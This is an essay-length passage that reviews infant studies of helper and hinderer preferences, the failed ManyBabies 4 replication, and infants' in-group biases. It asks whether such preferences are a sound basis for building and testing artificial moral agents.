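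In 2024 Alvin Tan produced a wider meta-analysis of 213 estimates from 65 papers, which included looking-time studies as well as manual choice. Li and colleagues analysed the 138 estimates in which infants selected one of two characters and found an average standardized effect (Cohen's d) of 0.33. This corresponds to about 65% of infants choosing the helpful or fair character, which agrees with the earlier collection of studies. Hamlin's laboratory contributed about a third of the 138 estimates, and its effects tended to be larger than those from other laboratories.

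It is hard to say how much of the two-thirds figure is due to publication bias. Li and colleagues fitted a statistical model of selective publication to the 138 estimates and found no clear evidence of bias, and the adjusted effect was slightly larger than the original (0.36). But the model was too imprecise to rule bias out. Its estimate of how much publication favoured significant results ranged from almost no chance of publishing them to a ratio of 2.56 in their favour.

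The calculation above also suggests that publication bias has a limited effect. If infants chose at random and journals favoured significant results by 4.7 to 1, the published average would rise by only about one percentage point, because so few studies would be significant. To raise it to two thirds in studies of 16 infants, journals would have to favour significant results by about 99 to 1. Other practices can inflate results much more. A team might keep testing infants until the result becomes significant, or decide whether to exclude a fussy baby after seeing which puppet it chose. Averaging published results does not reveal such decisions, and the surest remedy is a large study that fixes its rules in advance.

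### Thirty-seven laboratories, one protocol

ManyBabies is a consortium of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together and report the result whatever it is. Its fourth project, ManyBabies 4, repeated the hill scene, and the study was published in January 2025 as *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Hamlin was the senior author, so it is hard to dismiss the study as the work of people who misunderstood her procedure.

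The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plan before they collected data. Laboratories on five continents followed the same protocol and showed the same videos. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, which covers both age groups in the 2007 study, and kept 567 in the analysis. The social condition used the usual climber, and the nonsocial condition replaced it with a lifeless object, like the eyeless circle in that study.

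In the social condition, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. The published percentages fit a group of either 302 or 379 infants in this condition, so the margin of error is between five and six percentage points. Assuming the infants chose independently, this result is over a hundred million times as probable under random choice as it would be if two thirds of infants preferred the helper in this procedure. A weak preference is much harder to exclude, because the result is only about 7 to 11 times as probable under random choice as it would be if the true share were 55%.

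Even if infants have a weak preference for the helper, luck alone is a poor explanation for the gap between the 2007 and 2025 results. If 55% of infants favoured the helper, a study of 28 would get 26 or more helper choices, as the 2007 study did, about once in 67,000 attempts. Something else probably differed between the studies, either in what the infants saw or in how the researchers ran the sessions.

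In the nonsocial condition, 55.85% of infants chose the character that pushed the object up. This did not differ reliably from chance or from the social condition. If infants cared about the help itself, they should have chosen the upward pusher more often when it helped a climber, but they chose it slightly less often.

The team also checked whether the preference varied with how closely infants had attended to the videos, how clear their choices were, or various features of the children, laboratories and sessions. None of these interactions was significant, but the analyses were exploratory, and a sample of this size could miss a preference confined to a small subgroup.

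In May 2025, the journal published a correction about whether infants who had habituated to the show chose differently from those who had not. *Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025) reports no main effect of habituation once the social and nonsocial conditions were weighted equally (b = 0.20, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.63). This is weak evidence that habituation is irrelevant, because the Bayes factor favours "no effect" by only 1.73 to 1. The correction does not change the study's conclusions.

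The preference in the hill scene may be weaker than earlier studies estimated, may not exist, or may develop later. There is some evidence against later development, since Schlingloff and her co-authors found no preference at 15 months and Margoni and Surian found no effect of age.

### How far the forecasts missed

Li and colleagues tested after the fact whether the earlier studies could have predicted the replication results. Their team included Tan, Margoni and Michael Frank, who founded ManyBabies. Li knew each laboratory's procedure and the precision of its estimate when she made the forecasts, but she had not seen the results. Excluding laboratories with missing data left 33 results to forecast.

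They used four methods. The simplest predicted that every laboratory would get the average effect from the earlier studies. Another used meta-regression, which adjusts the prediction for features such as the infants' age, the type of scene and whether the show was live. Each method also had a version that corrected for publication bias, using the ratio of 4.7.

| Forecast | Replication's average effect minus the forecast (Cohen's d) | Average miss for a single laboratory | Laboratories below their forecast | Laboratories inside the 95% prediction interval |
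|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of earlier studies | −0.30 | 0.82 | 20 of 33 | 28 of 33 |
| Same, corrected for publication bias | −0.24 | 0.81 | 18 of 33 | 28 of 33 |
| Adjusted for study features | −0.32 | 0.79 | 19 of 33 | 28 of 33 |
| Adjusted and corrected | −0.26 | 0.79 | 17 of 33 | 29 of 33 |

The simplest forecast was off by 0.30, nearly as much as the entire effect it predicted. Correcting for publication bias reduced this error by only about a fifth, even though the correction assumed much stronger bias than the team had found in these studies. If that assumption is roughly right, most of the error has some other cause.

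Forecasts for single laboratories were much worse. For a laboratory with a forecast of 65%, an average-sized error would mean that about 29% or 89% of its infants chose the helper. Small samples explain a lot of this, since the 37 laboratories retained an average of only about 15 infants each, divided between two conditions. But the prediction intervals already allowed for small samples and were extremely wide, and four or five laboratories still fell outside them when one or two would be expected. Li and colleagues think that unmeasured differences between laboratories produced the extra variation. The preference could therefore depend on details of the procedure, but nobody has identified which details.

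Effects often shrink in multi-laboratory replications. Li and colleagues cite a comparison of 15 topics in psychology in which the average effect was nearly three times as large in meta-analyses as in such replications. The first ManyBabies project tested whether infants prefer the sing-song way adults talk to babies. The effect was about half the size found in the earlier literature (0.35 against 0.67) but still clear, so large collaborations can detect infants' preferences when these are strong enough. If the helper preference had also halved, about 57% of infants would have chosen the helper, which is above the range consistent with the ManyBabies 4 result. If it had shrunk to a third, the figure would be about 55%, at the upper edge of that range.

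### Video instead of puppets

Madeline Reinecke co-wrote the 2022 proposal to take tests of artificial moral cognition from developmental psychology. In *Are babies moral blank slates?*, which discusses the result for general readers, Reinecke (2025) points out that ManyBabies 4 replaced the live puppet show with a video. This meant every infant saw exactly the same thing, but it could also have affected how babies engaged with the characters. Video was one of several differences between the replication and the typical earlier study.

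| | 138 earlier estimates | ManyBabies 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Live show | 62% | None |
| Scene of helping and hindering | 62% | All |
| Infants chose between shapes | 28% | All |
| Infants chose between puppets | 50% | None |
| Average age | 13 months | 8 months |
| From Hamlin's laboratory | 34% | 3% |

The evidence on video is inconsistent. In their summary of the meta-analyses, Li and colleagues report that two features, the type of scene and whether it was live or filmed, affected how strongly infants preferred the helpful character when choosing by hand. This supports Reinecke's suggestion. But when they adjusted their forecast for the features of ManyBabies 4, the gap between the forecast and the result grew slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32. If film and simple shapes were known to weaken the preference enough to explain the failure, the adjusted forecast should have been much closer to the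 result. The adjustment was rough, though, because the features overlap in the earlier studies, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

Hamlin's own 2015 experiments count against the video explanation more directly. Those infants also watched a screen, and 39 of the 49 who saw a climber gazing uphill chose the helper. So video does not always abolish the preference, at least in her laboratory. Defenders of the video explanation would need to say how the ManyBabies video was different. Reinecke mentions the loose pupils in Scarf's show, and a detail like that could matter again. A new multi-laboratory study could test the effect of video by showing half the infants a live show and the other half a film of the same show. Li and colleagues recommend designs of this sort, in which laboratories deliberately vary a few features instead of standardising everything.

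### One scene and one measure

Another reply is that ManyBabies 4 tested only the hill scene, not the box, ball or elephant scenes. This is correct, and the study's stated conclusion covers only the hill. Some of the other scenes also provide evidence that the hill could not. In four experiments, Woo found that infants and toddlers evaluated two helpers differently, in line with how well children of their age understand the steps people take towards a goal. A random preference would not be expected to follow that understanding.

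But most studies of the other scenes have also had small samples, and Salvadori's two attempts to replicate the box scene failed, as did an unpublished attempt by Hamlin. Woo and colleagues' argument from the variety of scenes depends on each of the separate results being real. If researchers and journals tend to publish successes and leave out failures, positive results can accumulate across many scenes even when the effect is weak. The hill scene had also been studied the most, and its inventors helped design the replication, so the failure to replicate it should lower confidence in scenes that have had less scrutiny.

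Critics also object that ManyBabies 4 used only one measure, a single reach per infant. Babies might reach for a shape because it is nearer their preferred hand. In 2017 Nighbor and colleagues had already raised the problem of relying on a single choice. Random reaching would pull the result towards 50% and could hide a real preference, but about 70% of the infants would have to reach at random for a true preference of two thirds to look like 55%. The earlier studies also used reaching and found a preference of about two thirds despite any noise in the measure, so reaching would have to have been far noisier in ManyBabies 4. The clarity of infants' choices also made no significant difference to the result.

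The objection to the measure is the weakest of these replies, and the point that the replication tested only one scene is the strongest. None of them justifies the specific claim that six- and ten-month-olds reliably reach for the helper from the hill scene.

### Newborns and one-year-olds

Studies since the replication have mostly used measures other than reaching. In 2025 Geraci and colleagues reported that newborns only days old looked longer at helpful interactions than at hindering ones. This would be striking if it holds up, because newborns have had almost no time to learn about helping. But it would show only that they respond differently to the two scenes, not that they like the helper. Newborns see poorly and may look longer at one pattern of movement than another. Other laboratories have not yet repeated the newborn study, as was also true of the 2007 study when it came out.

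A 2026 study tested infants' expectations instead. The University of Toronto's *Infants make nuanced moral character judgments as early as 12 months old* describes how Norman Zeng, Inderpreet Gill and Jessica Sommerville showed animated shapes to more than 250 infants aged 12 to 24 months. A "villain" chased and hit a "victim". In one version a "hero" tried to protect the victim, and in another a bystander watched and did nothing. One of these characters then divided four strawberries between two newcomers, either equally or unequally.

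Infants looked longer when a hero or a victim divided the strawberries unfairly, and when a villain divided them fairly. They had no clear expectation about bystanders. The researchers take this to mean that infants see character as a range, with some individuals in between good and bad.

The infants in Toronto seem to have applied what they learned about a character to a new kind of act and new recipients, unlike the infants in the studies that Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues cite. If so, infants would have a reason to favour a helper that has only helped someone else. The Toronto study also used animations, which is another reason to doubt that film prevents infants from following social events.

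Infants expected fairness from the victim but not from the bystander, which is puzzling because neither had done anything to show that it was fair. Infants may have sorted the characters by sympathy instead of by conduct. A simple association between each character and how pleasant its scene was would not explain the result, because infants should then have thought badly of the victim.

The study cannot replace the result that ManyBabies 4 failed to find. It measured what infants expected of characters, not which ones they preferred, and all of its infants were older than those in the replication. Infants that age have had a year or more to learn how people behave. The researchers checked two sources of social experience, daycare and siblings, and found that neither alone predicted how well an infant told the characters apart, but the two together did. This is weak evidence that experience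 matters, because a combined effect that appears after two separate tests have found nothing could easily be due to chance.

### Whether babies are blank slates after all

Reinecke asks whether the replication vindicates John Locke's view that the mind begins as a blank slate and learns everything from experience, and answers "perhaps". She suggests that the infants may have been too young to have learned right from wrong, or that something more complicated may be happening. She quotes Frank's warning that "we shouldn't be so quick to jump to conclusions" about whether the original finding was wrong. She considers the study a well-executed test that did not support the hypothesis that infants prefer helpers.

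Her caution is justified, because the infants in ManyBabies 4 may have understood who helped the climber and not cared. A blank slate would also be hard to reconcile with the Toronto results, unless infants learn a great deal in their first year. That is possible, and we would expect it if Railton is right that children learn rapidly from social experience.

### Which uses of the findings suffer

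The replication most weakens plans to build infants' social evaluation into a machine as its starting state, because the largest study of the best-known scene found no preference for helpers. Much of the argument that this preference is unlearned relied on small looking-time studies of three-month-olds, but over 300 older infants, tested with a more direct measure, did not show it. A builder could still decide that a machine should start out favouring helpers, but could no longer cite infants' preference as an established reason.

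Small samples, more than the ManyBabies 4 result, also weaken plans to use infants' abilities as milestones. Much of the proposed sequence comes from experiments in which one age group showed a significant preference and a younger one did not. If two groups of 16 infants have the same true preference of two thirds, there is about a 28% chance that only one group will reach significance. Some of the steps that a training programme would copy may therefore be due to chance.

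Tests of machine behaviour can still be useful after the replication failure, because they do not depend on how many babies would pass. The hill scene and its controls remain a sensible way to test whether a machine can tell helpers from hinderers and act on the difference. Builders would have to stop describing a pass as "infant-level" social evaluation, because nobody knows what level that is. The failure affects Mao and colleagues' experiment on trained agents even less, because they based it on toddlers' helping rather than infants' preferences.

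## Whether infant preferences are worth copying

Even if a better replication showed that infants do prefer helpers, and the other findings held too, a builder who wanted to copy these preferences would still face objections. No replication could show whether the preferences are good, or whether a machine that had them would behave as a child does.

### Babies who favour the puppet that does harm

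An infant's preference for something does not make it right. This is easy to overlook with helping, because most adults share the babies' preference. The babies' choices are much harder to approve of in a 2013 study by Hamlin, Neha Mahajan, Zoe Liberman and Karen Wynn.

Each infant first chose between graham crackers and green beans. Two rabbit puppets then tasted both foods. One rabbit liked the food the infant had chosen and disliked the other food, and the second rabbit had the opposite tastes. Next, one of the rabbits dropped a ball it was playing with. One dog puppet returned the ball and another ran off with it, and the infant then reached for one of the dogs. The puppeteer in the ball scenes did not know whether the rabbit shared the infant's taste, and the experimenter who offered the dogs did not know which one had helped.

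When the rabbit shared the infant's taste, 12 of 16 nine-month-olds and all eight 14-month-olds chose the dog that gave the ball back. When the rabbit had the opposite taste, 13 of 16 nine-month-olds and all eight 14-month-olds chose the dog that ran off with it.

A second experiment added a neutral puppet that only jumped up and down. The table shows the 14-month-olds' choices in both experiments.

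| Choice | Rabbit shared the infant's taste | Rabbit had the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|
| Helper or harmer | 8 of 8 chose the helper | 8 of 8 chose the harmer |
| Helper or neutral puppet | 12 of 16 chose the helper | 13 of 16 chose the neutral puppet |
| Harmer or neutral puppet | 11 of 16 chose the neutral puppet | 15 of 16 chose the harmer |

The 14-month-olds preferred a dog that robbed the rabbit with different tastes over a puppet that had left it alone, which goes beyond withholding sympathy. The nine-month-olds were less consistent, with no reliable preference for either rabbit's helpers or harmers in the second experiment. The bias may strengthen with age, or the difference may be due to chance, since the groups were small.

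The researchers think that the preference is probably related to the group biases that appear later. They do not claim that the infants thought of bean-lovers as a group, since each infant had to judge only one rabbit. According to UBC News' *Friend or foe babies choose sides early* (2013), Hamlin said that hostility between groups is not inevitable, but that adults raising children should confront these biases "head-on". Hamlin, a leading defender of the moral core, therefore thinks that upbringing should correct some of what infants prefer.

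Race can have a similar effect. Woo and colleagues describe an experiment in which White 15-month-olds preferred a fair distributor to an unfair one when both were White. When the fair distributor was Asian and the unfair one White, they had no preference.

### Choosing which preferences to copy

The best reply is that a builder can copy infants' preference for helpers without their bias against those who are different. This is sensible, but the builder needs a standard for deciding which preferences to keep, and infants' preferences do not provide one.

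A builder who copied the infants' strongest preferences would copy a bias against those who are different. In the second experiment, 28 of 32 14-month-olds chose the less helpful or more harmful puppet when the rabbit had different tastes from their own, whereas 23 of 32 chose the more helpful or less harmful one when it shared their tastes. Keeping only the preferences that survive into adulthood would not exclude this bias because, as Woo and colleagues point out, adults around the world also favour their own groups. The builder could reasonably keep the preferences that people still endorse after thinking them over, but the justification would then be people's considered judgement, and the babies' agreement would add little to it.

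Infants may not regard the acts they dislike as wrong. *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy*, a study of infants' choice of social partners, leaves open whether they see an unfair act as wrong or just unusual. It suggests testing whether infants also think badly of someone who breaks a rule unrelated to morality. If they do, they might dislike unfairness only because it is unusual.

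Copying only the good preferences also requires a way to separate them from the bad ones. In the moose show, eight-month-olds favoured whoever treated a disliked character badly. Their choices, like those in the food study, fit a rule that multiplies the effect of an act by the infant's opinion of its target. The only difference is why the infants disliked the target, which had slammed a lid in the moose show and disliked crackers in the food study. An agent given this rule will show both preferences unless something limits what can lower its opinion of a character.

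A designer can write a program by hand to judge conduct and ignore taste. A trained neural network may have no single setting to change, but a tester can still check for the bias by showing the agent the same scenes twice, with only the rabbit's tastes reversed. If the agent switches to the other dog, it has the bias.

How a builder should correct this preference also depends on its cause. Hamlin and her colleagues suggest that infants may think a dissimilar character deserves punishment, may enjoy its misfortune, or may see anyone who mistreats it as an ally. A builder could leave out the enjoyment of misfortune without losing much. Working out who is allied with whom is useful, so a builder would want to keep that ability but prevent it from determining whom the agent favours.

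### Opening a door for a burglar

Preferring helpers can also make an agent favour the wrong person even when it has no bias against anyone. If a burglar is struggling with the lock of a house, and one passer-by opens the door for him while another holds it shut, an agent that favours whoever advances a struggling character's goal will favour the one who opens it. The scene has the same structure as the box show, where one puppet lifts the lid and another slams it.

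In Ullman and colleagues' model, a burglar's accomplice counts as a helper because he increases the burglar's expected reward. Better goal inference would not change this, because the calculation leaves out the homeowner.

A builder could make the agent count the homeowner's interests too. Suppose the break-in benefits the burglar by 4 and harms the owner by 10. An agent that weighs them equally scores opening the door at 4 − 10 = −6, so it favours the passer-by who holds it shut. But if the burglar is starving and wants a loaf of bread that is worth 10 to him and 1 to the owner, opening the door scores 10 − 1 = +9. Some people would accept that answer, while others think theft is wrong even then. The builder has to decide whether the agent's standard should treat ownership as mattering in itself, which is a moral question rather than one about babies.

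Defenders of the infant findings can reply that infants do not always favour helpers. The eight-month-olds liked a moose that took the unhelpful elephant's ball, which suggests that they consider how the target has behaved. Meristo and Surian offer some further support, as they found that infants looked longer when the victim was an unfair distributor. Infants looked for an average of 11.9 seconds when a newcomer hit the unfair distributor and 6.4 seconds when it hit the fair one. When a hand took a strawberry instead, the averages were 17.1 seconds for the unfair distributor and 7.4 seconds for the fair one.

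These results are hard to interpret. In an earlier study by the same researchers, infants had also looked longer when the unfair distributor received a reward, so they may just have found that distributor more interesting. To check this, the researchers ran a control in which a character moved a cup near one of the distributors without helping or harming it. The infants looked about equally long in both cases (8.8 and 7.8 seconds). This counts against the idea that they just found the unfair distributor more interesting, but not decisively, because the difference between the control and either main experiment fell just short of significance (p = 0.08 in both comparisons) and only eight infants saw each ending.

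Meristo and Surian suggest that infants look longer at a coherent sequence, in which one bad act follows another. The hindered duck in the moose show was meant to rule out a similar explanation, that infants match bad with bad. The looking times therefore show at most that infants connected the two events, not that they thought the unfair distributor deserved its treatment.

This evidence also doesn't quite fit the burglar's case. The elephant was trying to recover a ball it had been playing with, and helping it would have wronged nobody. Helping the burglar is wrong because of the purpose the help serves, whatever he has done before. The table shows whom an agent would favour under three rules.

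| Scene | Favour whoever helps | Judge the person's past conduct | Judge what the help brings about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman with a clean record is locked out of her own house | Whoever opens the door | Whoever opens the door | Whoever opens the door |
| A known thief drops his own wallet | Whoever returns it | Whoever takes it | Whoever returns it |
| A man with a clean record breaks into a stranger's house | Whoever opens the door | Whoever opens the door | Whoever holds it shut |
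| A known thief breaks into a stranger's house | Whoever opens the door | Whoever holds it shut | Whoever holds it shut |

The moose show resembles the wallet scene, where the eight-month-olds' rule favours robbing the thief. Many adults would disagree, because the thief's record does not entitle a stranger to his wallet. The break-in by a man with a clean record matters most to someone building an assistant, because the assistant will often get requests from people it knows nothing about.

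In the closest infant evidence, described by Woo and colleagues, six-month-olds preferred a bystander that stepped between an attacker and its victim to one that moved elsewhere. The protector blocked the attacker's goal, so these infants cannot have been favouring whoever helps a character get what it wants. But the victim was in full view, whereas a burglar's victim may be asleep or away. The infants also did not choose between someone who stopped the attacker and someone who assisted it. A closer test would show the owner putting a toy in a box and leaving, and then a stranger struggling with the lid.

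### Morality as something people make together

Choosing among infants' moral capacities assumes that infants have some. Carpendale and Wallbridge (2023), in *From action to ethics*, reject this assumption, arguing that babies are not born knowing about morality or anything else. Their account starts with relationships, whereas many theories start with separate minds and must then explain why those minds care about one another. Human babies are helpless and need care, so they grow up among people who respond to them. On their account, thinking develops out of these exchanges, concern for others is part of the exchanges from the beginning, and views about right and wrong come later, as people with conflicting perspectives reach agreement.

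Some of Carpendale and Wallbridge's evidence comes from observing children at home. A ten-month-old who saw his mother massaging his father's sore back stopped nursing, sat up and rubbed the back too. A girl of two and a half told her mother, who was unwell, that she would help her feel better, and brought her a toy. Both acts look like comforting, but Carpendale and Wallbridge think it very unlikely that the baby understood his act as comforting; he was joining in with what his mother was doing.

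Helping, sharing and comforting also tend to be uncorrelated in early childhood. If one underlying concern for others produced all three, a child who was quick to help should also be quick to share. On the view that each behaviour grows out of different family routines, the three should develop separately. Other psychologists reply that the concern is the same but each behaviour requires different skills, which would also explain the lack of correlation. The home observations illustrate the family-routines view but do little to test it.

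*Development of Moral Cognition* (Forbes, Kaufman and Killen, 2024) reviews an experiment that gives firmer support to the idea that interaction shapes helping. Parents' praise and encouragement in one trial increased infants' helping in the next. The effect appeared at the start of the second year of life but not at the end, so what sustains helping seems to change within months.

A builder who accepted Carpendale and Wallbridge's account would start by having the system spend a long time in shared activities with people who respond to it, rather than by programming a concept of helping. Its early training would contain nothing labelled as moral. Carpendale and Wallbridge also recommend observing a few children in detail over time, because averages across many children can hide different routes to the same behaviour. For a machine, this would mean recording how each behaviour first appeared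 and changed during training, as well as scoring the finished system.

### Learning from people and learning about them

Heyes asks in *Is morality a gadget?* whether people inherit morality through culture, as they inherit reading, but she does not claim to know. She objects that psychologists too readily assume an ability is genetic because it appears early, even though infants learn very fast. She wants them to check whether an ability varies with children's experience before calling it innate.

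She distinguishes learning about people from learning from them, and only the second kind transmits culture. A child who learns to recognise faces by seeing them is learning about people, and it doesn't matter whether those people can recognise anyone. But nobody can learn to read aloud by listening to people who can't read, because the reader's skill has to pass to the learner.

Moral rules can pass from one person to another without any teaching. In one of Heyes's examples, a child trying to work out whom to bow to guesses that it should be anyone bigger. Adults look pleased or uncomfortable when the child bows. They react this way because they accept a rule about bowing, so their reactions reveal the rule even if they don't intend to teach it.

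Unwanted lessons can spread in the same way. Heyes discusses a study of parents talking about a picture book with their four-year-olds. The parents were as likely to say that children should help members of other groups as members of their own. But they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why members of their own group deserved help, which may have suggested to the children that the obligation to their own group was stronger. A filter that removed openly prejudiced statements from a machine's training data would miss this, because each of the parents' statements was acceptable by itself.

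A builder applying Heyes's distinction would consider who corrects a system and why they react as they do. A system that only watches people can learn what they will object to without adopting any of their standards. If human raters approve of answers because they sound kind, the system may learn to sound kind. The raters could pass on a concern for fairness only if their approval depended on whether the answer was fair. The builder could check this by giving them well-written unfair answers and clumsy fair ones.

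### Children who argue with the rules

Forbes and colleagues emphasise reasoning more than either account does. Melanie Killen, a developmental psychologist at the University of Maryland, studies how children judge unfairness and exclusion. She and her co-authors accept that infants may be predisposed towards morality, but note that the infant experiments measure preferences, not obligations. They use "moral judgment" to mean a judgment involving an obligation that also holds in other places and does not depend on anyone's permission. Interviewers test whether children make such judgments by comparing their answers about hitting with their answers about breaking a convention, such as putting toys away in the wrong place.

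One study tested how closely preferences and judgments are connected. Children aged two to four completed a task that measured their preferences between wrongdoers and answered simplified interview questions about the same kinds of act. Their preferences and answers were related among the older children but not the younger ones. A toddler's preference may therefore be weak evidence of what that toddler considers wrong.

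Reasoning can also lead children to reject an unequal arrangement. In a study by Elenbaas and Killen, African American and European American children learned that hospitals serving one group had fewer medical supplies than hospitals serving the other. Children of 10 and 11 judged the inequality more harshly than children of 5 and 6. But children's judgments also depend on whether they benefit from the inequality. When Rizzo and Killen randomly placed 3- to 8-year-olds on the winning or losing side of an unequal arrangement, the losers criticised it more. Even the older winners seldom corrected the inequality. They more often divided new resources equally, which left the original gap in place.

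A builder following Killen would test a system's reasons and whether it can challenge a rule, as well as which character it prefers. The interview questions are easy to adapt. The tester would say that the operator permits an immoral act, ask whether the act is still wrong, and then repeat the question for a breach of convention. A language model may give the right answers because it was trained on many similar discussions, so the experiment with winners and losers is more informative. The tester would give the agent the smaller share, then the larger one, and see whether its judgement of the division changes.

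### What the moral core can still explain

Defenders of the moral core can accept most of this, since they already expect teaching and experience to build on the core. Woo and colleagues cite evidence of continuity. Children aged three to five who watched the box and ball shows called the helpers nicer and said the hinderers should be punished. In a longitudinal study, infants who were more likely to prefer prosocial characters had fewer callous and unemotional traits at age four, according to their caregivers.

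This link with later character is the strongest reason to think the early preferences matter, but a core is only one possible explanation. A warm and responsive family could both encourage an infant to like helpful puppets and raise a more caring four-year-old, as Carpendale and Wallbridge would expect. Woo and colleagues themselves call for measuring how often infants see or receive help.

For builders, the disagreement is mainly about what to provide before training and what to let the system learn. Someone who believes in an innate moral core might start with goal inference and a preference for helpers, then add experience. Someone persuaded by the cultural accounts would put the same effort into the system's partners and the feedback it receives. Both approaches have to go beyond the infant's preferences, since none of these researchers thinks six-month-olds have adult morality.

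### The same behaviour from a different cause

A machine has never been hungry, comforted or carried. If infants' behaviour depends on such experiences, a machine that behaves like an infant in a test may do so for a different reason, and may behave differently in other situations.

Carpendale and Wallbridge give an example from helping. They think that toddlers first help because they enjoy taking part in what adults are doing, and that their reasons change as they learn how their actions affect people. They cite a proposed sequence of four stages:

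- a liking for interaction with others;
- a wish to see actions completed;
- concern for other people's welfare;
- a sense of obligation.

The robot that finished other agents' actions to reduce its prediction error behaved like a toddler who wants actions completed, but it had no liking for company. If that liking leads children to care about others, nothing would lead the robot to develop the same concern.

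Feelings may depend on the body in a similar way. Newborns often cry when they hear other babies cry. Heyes concludes that babies probably learn this response, which looks like inherited sympathy, by hearing themselves cry when they are distressed. She points out that newborns cry more at a recording of their own cries than at another newborn's, and more at a newborn's cries than at a six-month-old's. A machine could learn to detect crying and fetch a parent, but it would not have learned this from its own distress.

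A child and an artificial agent could also behave identically in a joint task but differently when each works alone. Forbes and colleagues describe a study in which children of about four disliked having either more or less than a partner when the two had worked together, but did not object to unequal shares when they had done the task alone. The tall agent in Mao and colleagues' fruit world also avoided having more than its partner, because its reward included a penalty for getting ahead. But that penalty applied whether or not the partner had contributed anything.

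In Heyes's example, a father's occasional approval might be enough to keep a girl sharing her toys when he is away, especially once her playmates' pleasure has become rewarding in itself. Heyes adds that this habit would still not be a general norm of sharing. Having the habit without the norm could be dangerous in a machine, since a household robot trained to hand people whatever they reach for might hand a toddler a kitchen knife.

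### When the mechanism matters

The best reply is that a machine can match a child's behaviour without working like a child. If a care-home robot's job is to pick up dropped walking sticks, it makes no difference to the residents whether it enjoys their company. People's motives are often uncertain too. In a study that Carpendale and Wallbridge discuss, two-year-olds' pupils widened more when they could not help an adult in need than when they or someone else helped. The researchers took this as a sign that the children wanted the adult to receive help. Carpendale and Wallbridge argue that the children might equally have wanted to join in or to see the task finished. If such doubts do not stop people from valuing a toddler's help, the reply goes, they should not stop a builder from using a reliable machine.

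Testing an agent's choices works as long as its job resembles the test. If an agent chooses correctly in all 200 scenes of a test, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1.5% of scenes drawn from the same source. The result gives no such assurance about other kinds of scene, where the agent's behaviour depends on how it produced its correct answers. For example, an agent that favours anyone who opens a door could get a perfect score if the test included no burglars, but it would also favour a burglar who opened one.

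The reply also fails when a builder treats infant behaviour as a sign of later development. Preferring helpers in infancy predicted fewer callous traits at age four, but in children who shared a human body and upbringing. A machine that passed the same test would have neither, so its score would not predict how its character will develop with more training. Using infants' abilities as milestones has the same problem, because reaching one stage is a reason to expect the next only if the process that led the machine to the first also leads to the next.

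A shared human mechanism does not guarantee good generalisation, since young children who readily help may not readily share or comfort. But people have long experience of how children's behaviour changes as they grow up, and they watch and correct it along the way. A builder has much less experience with a new type of machine, and would have to test helping, sharing and comforting separately, then test them again after any further training.
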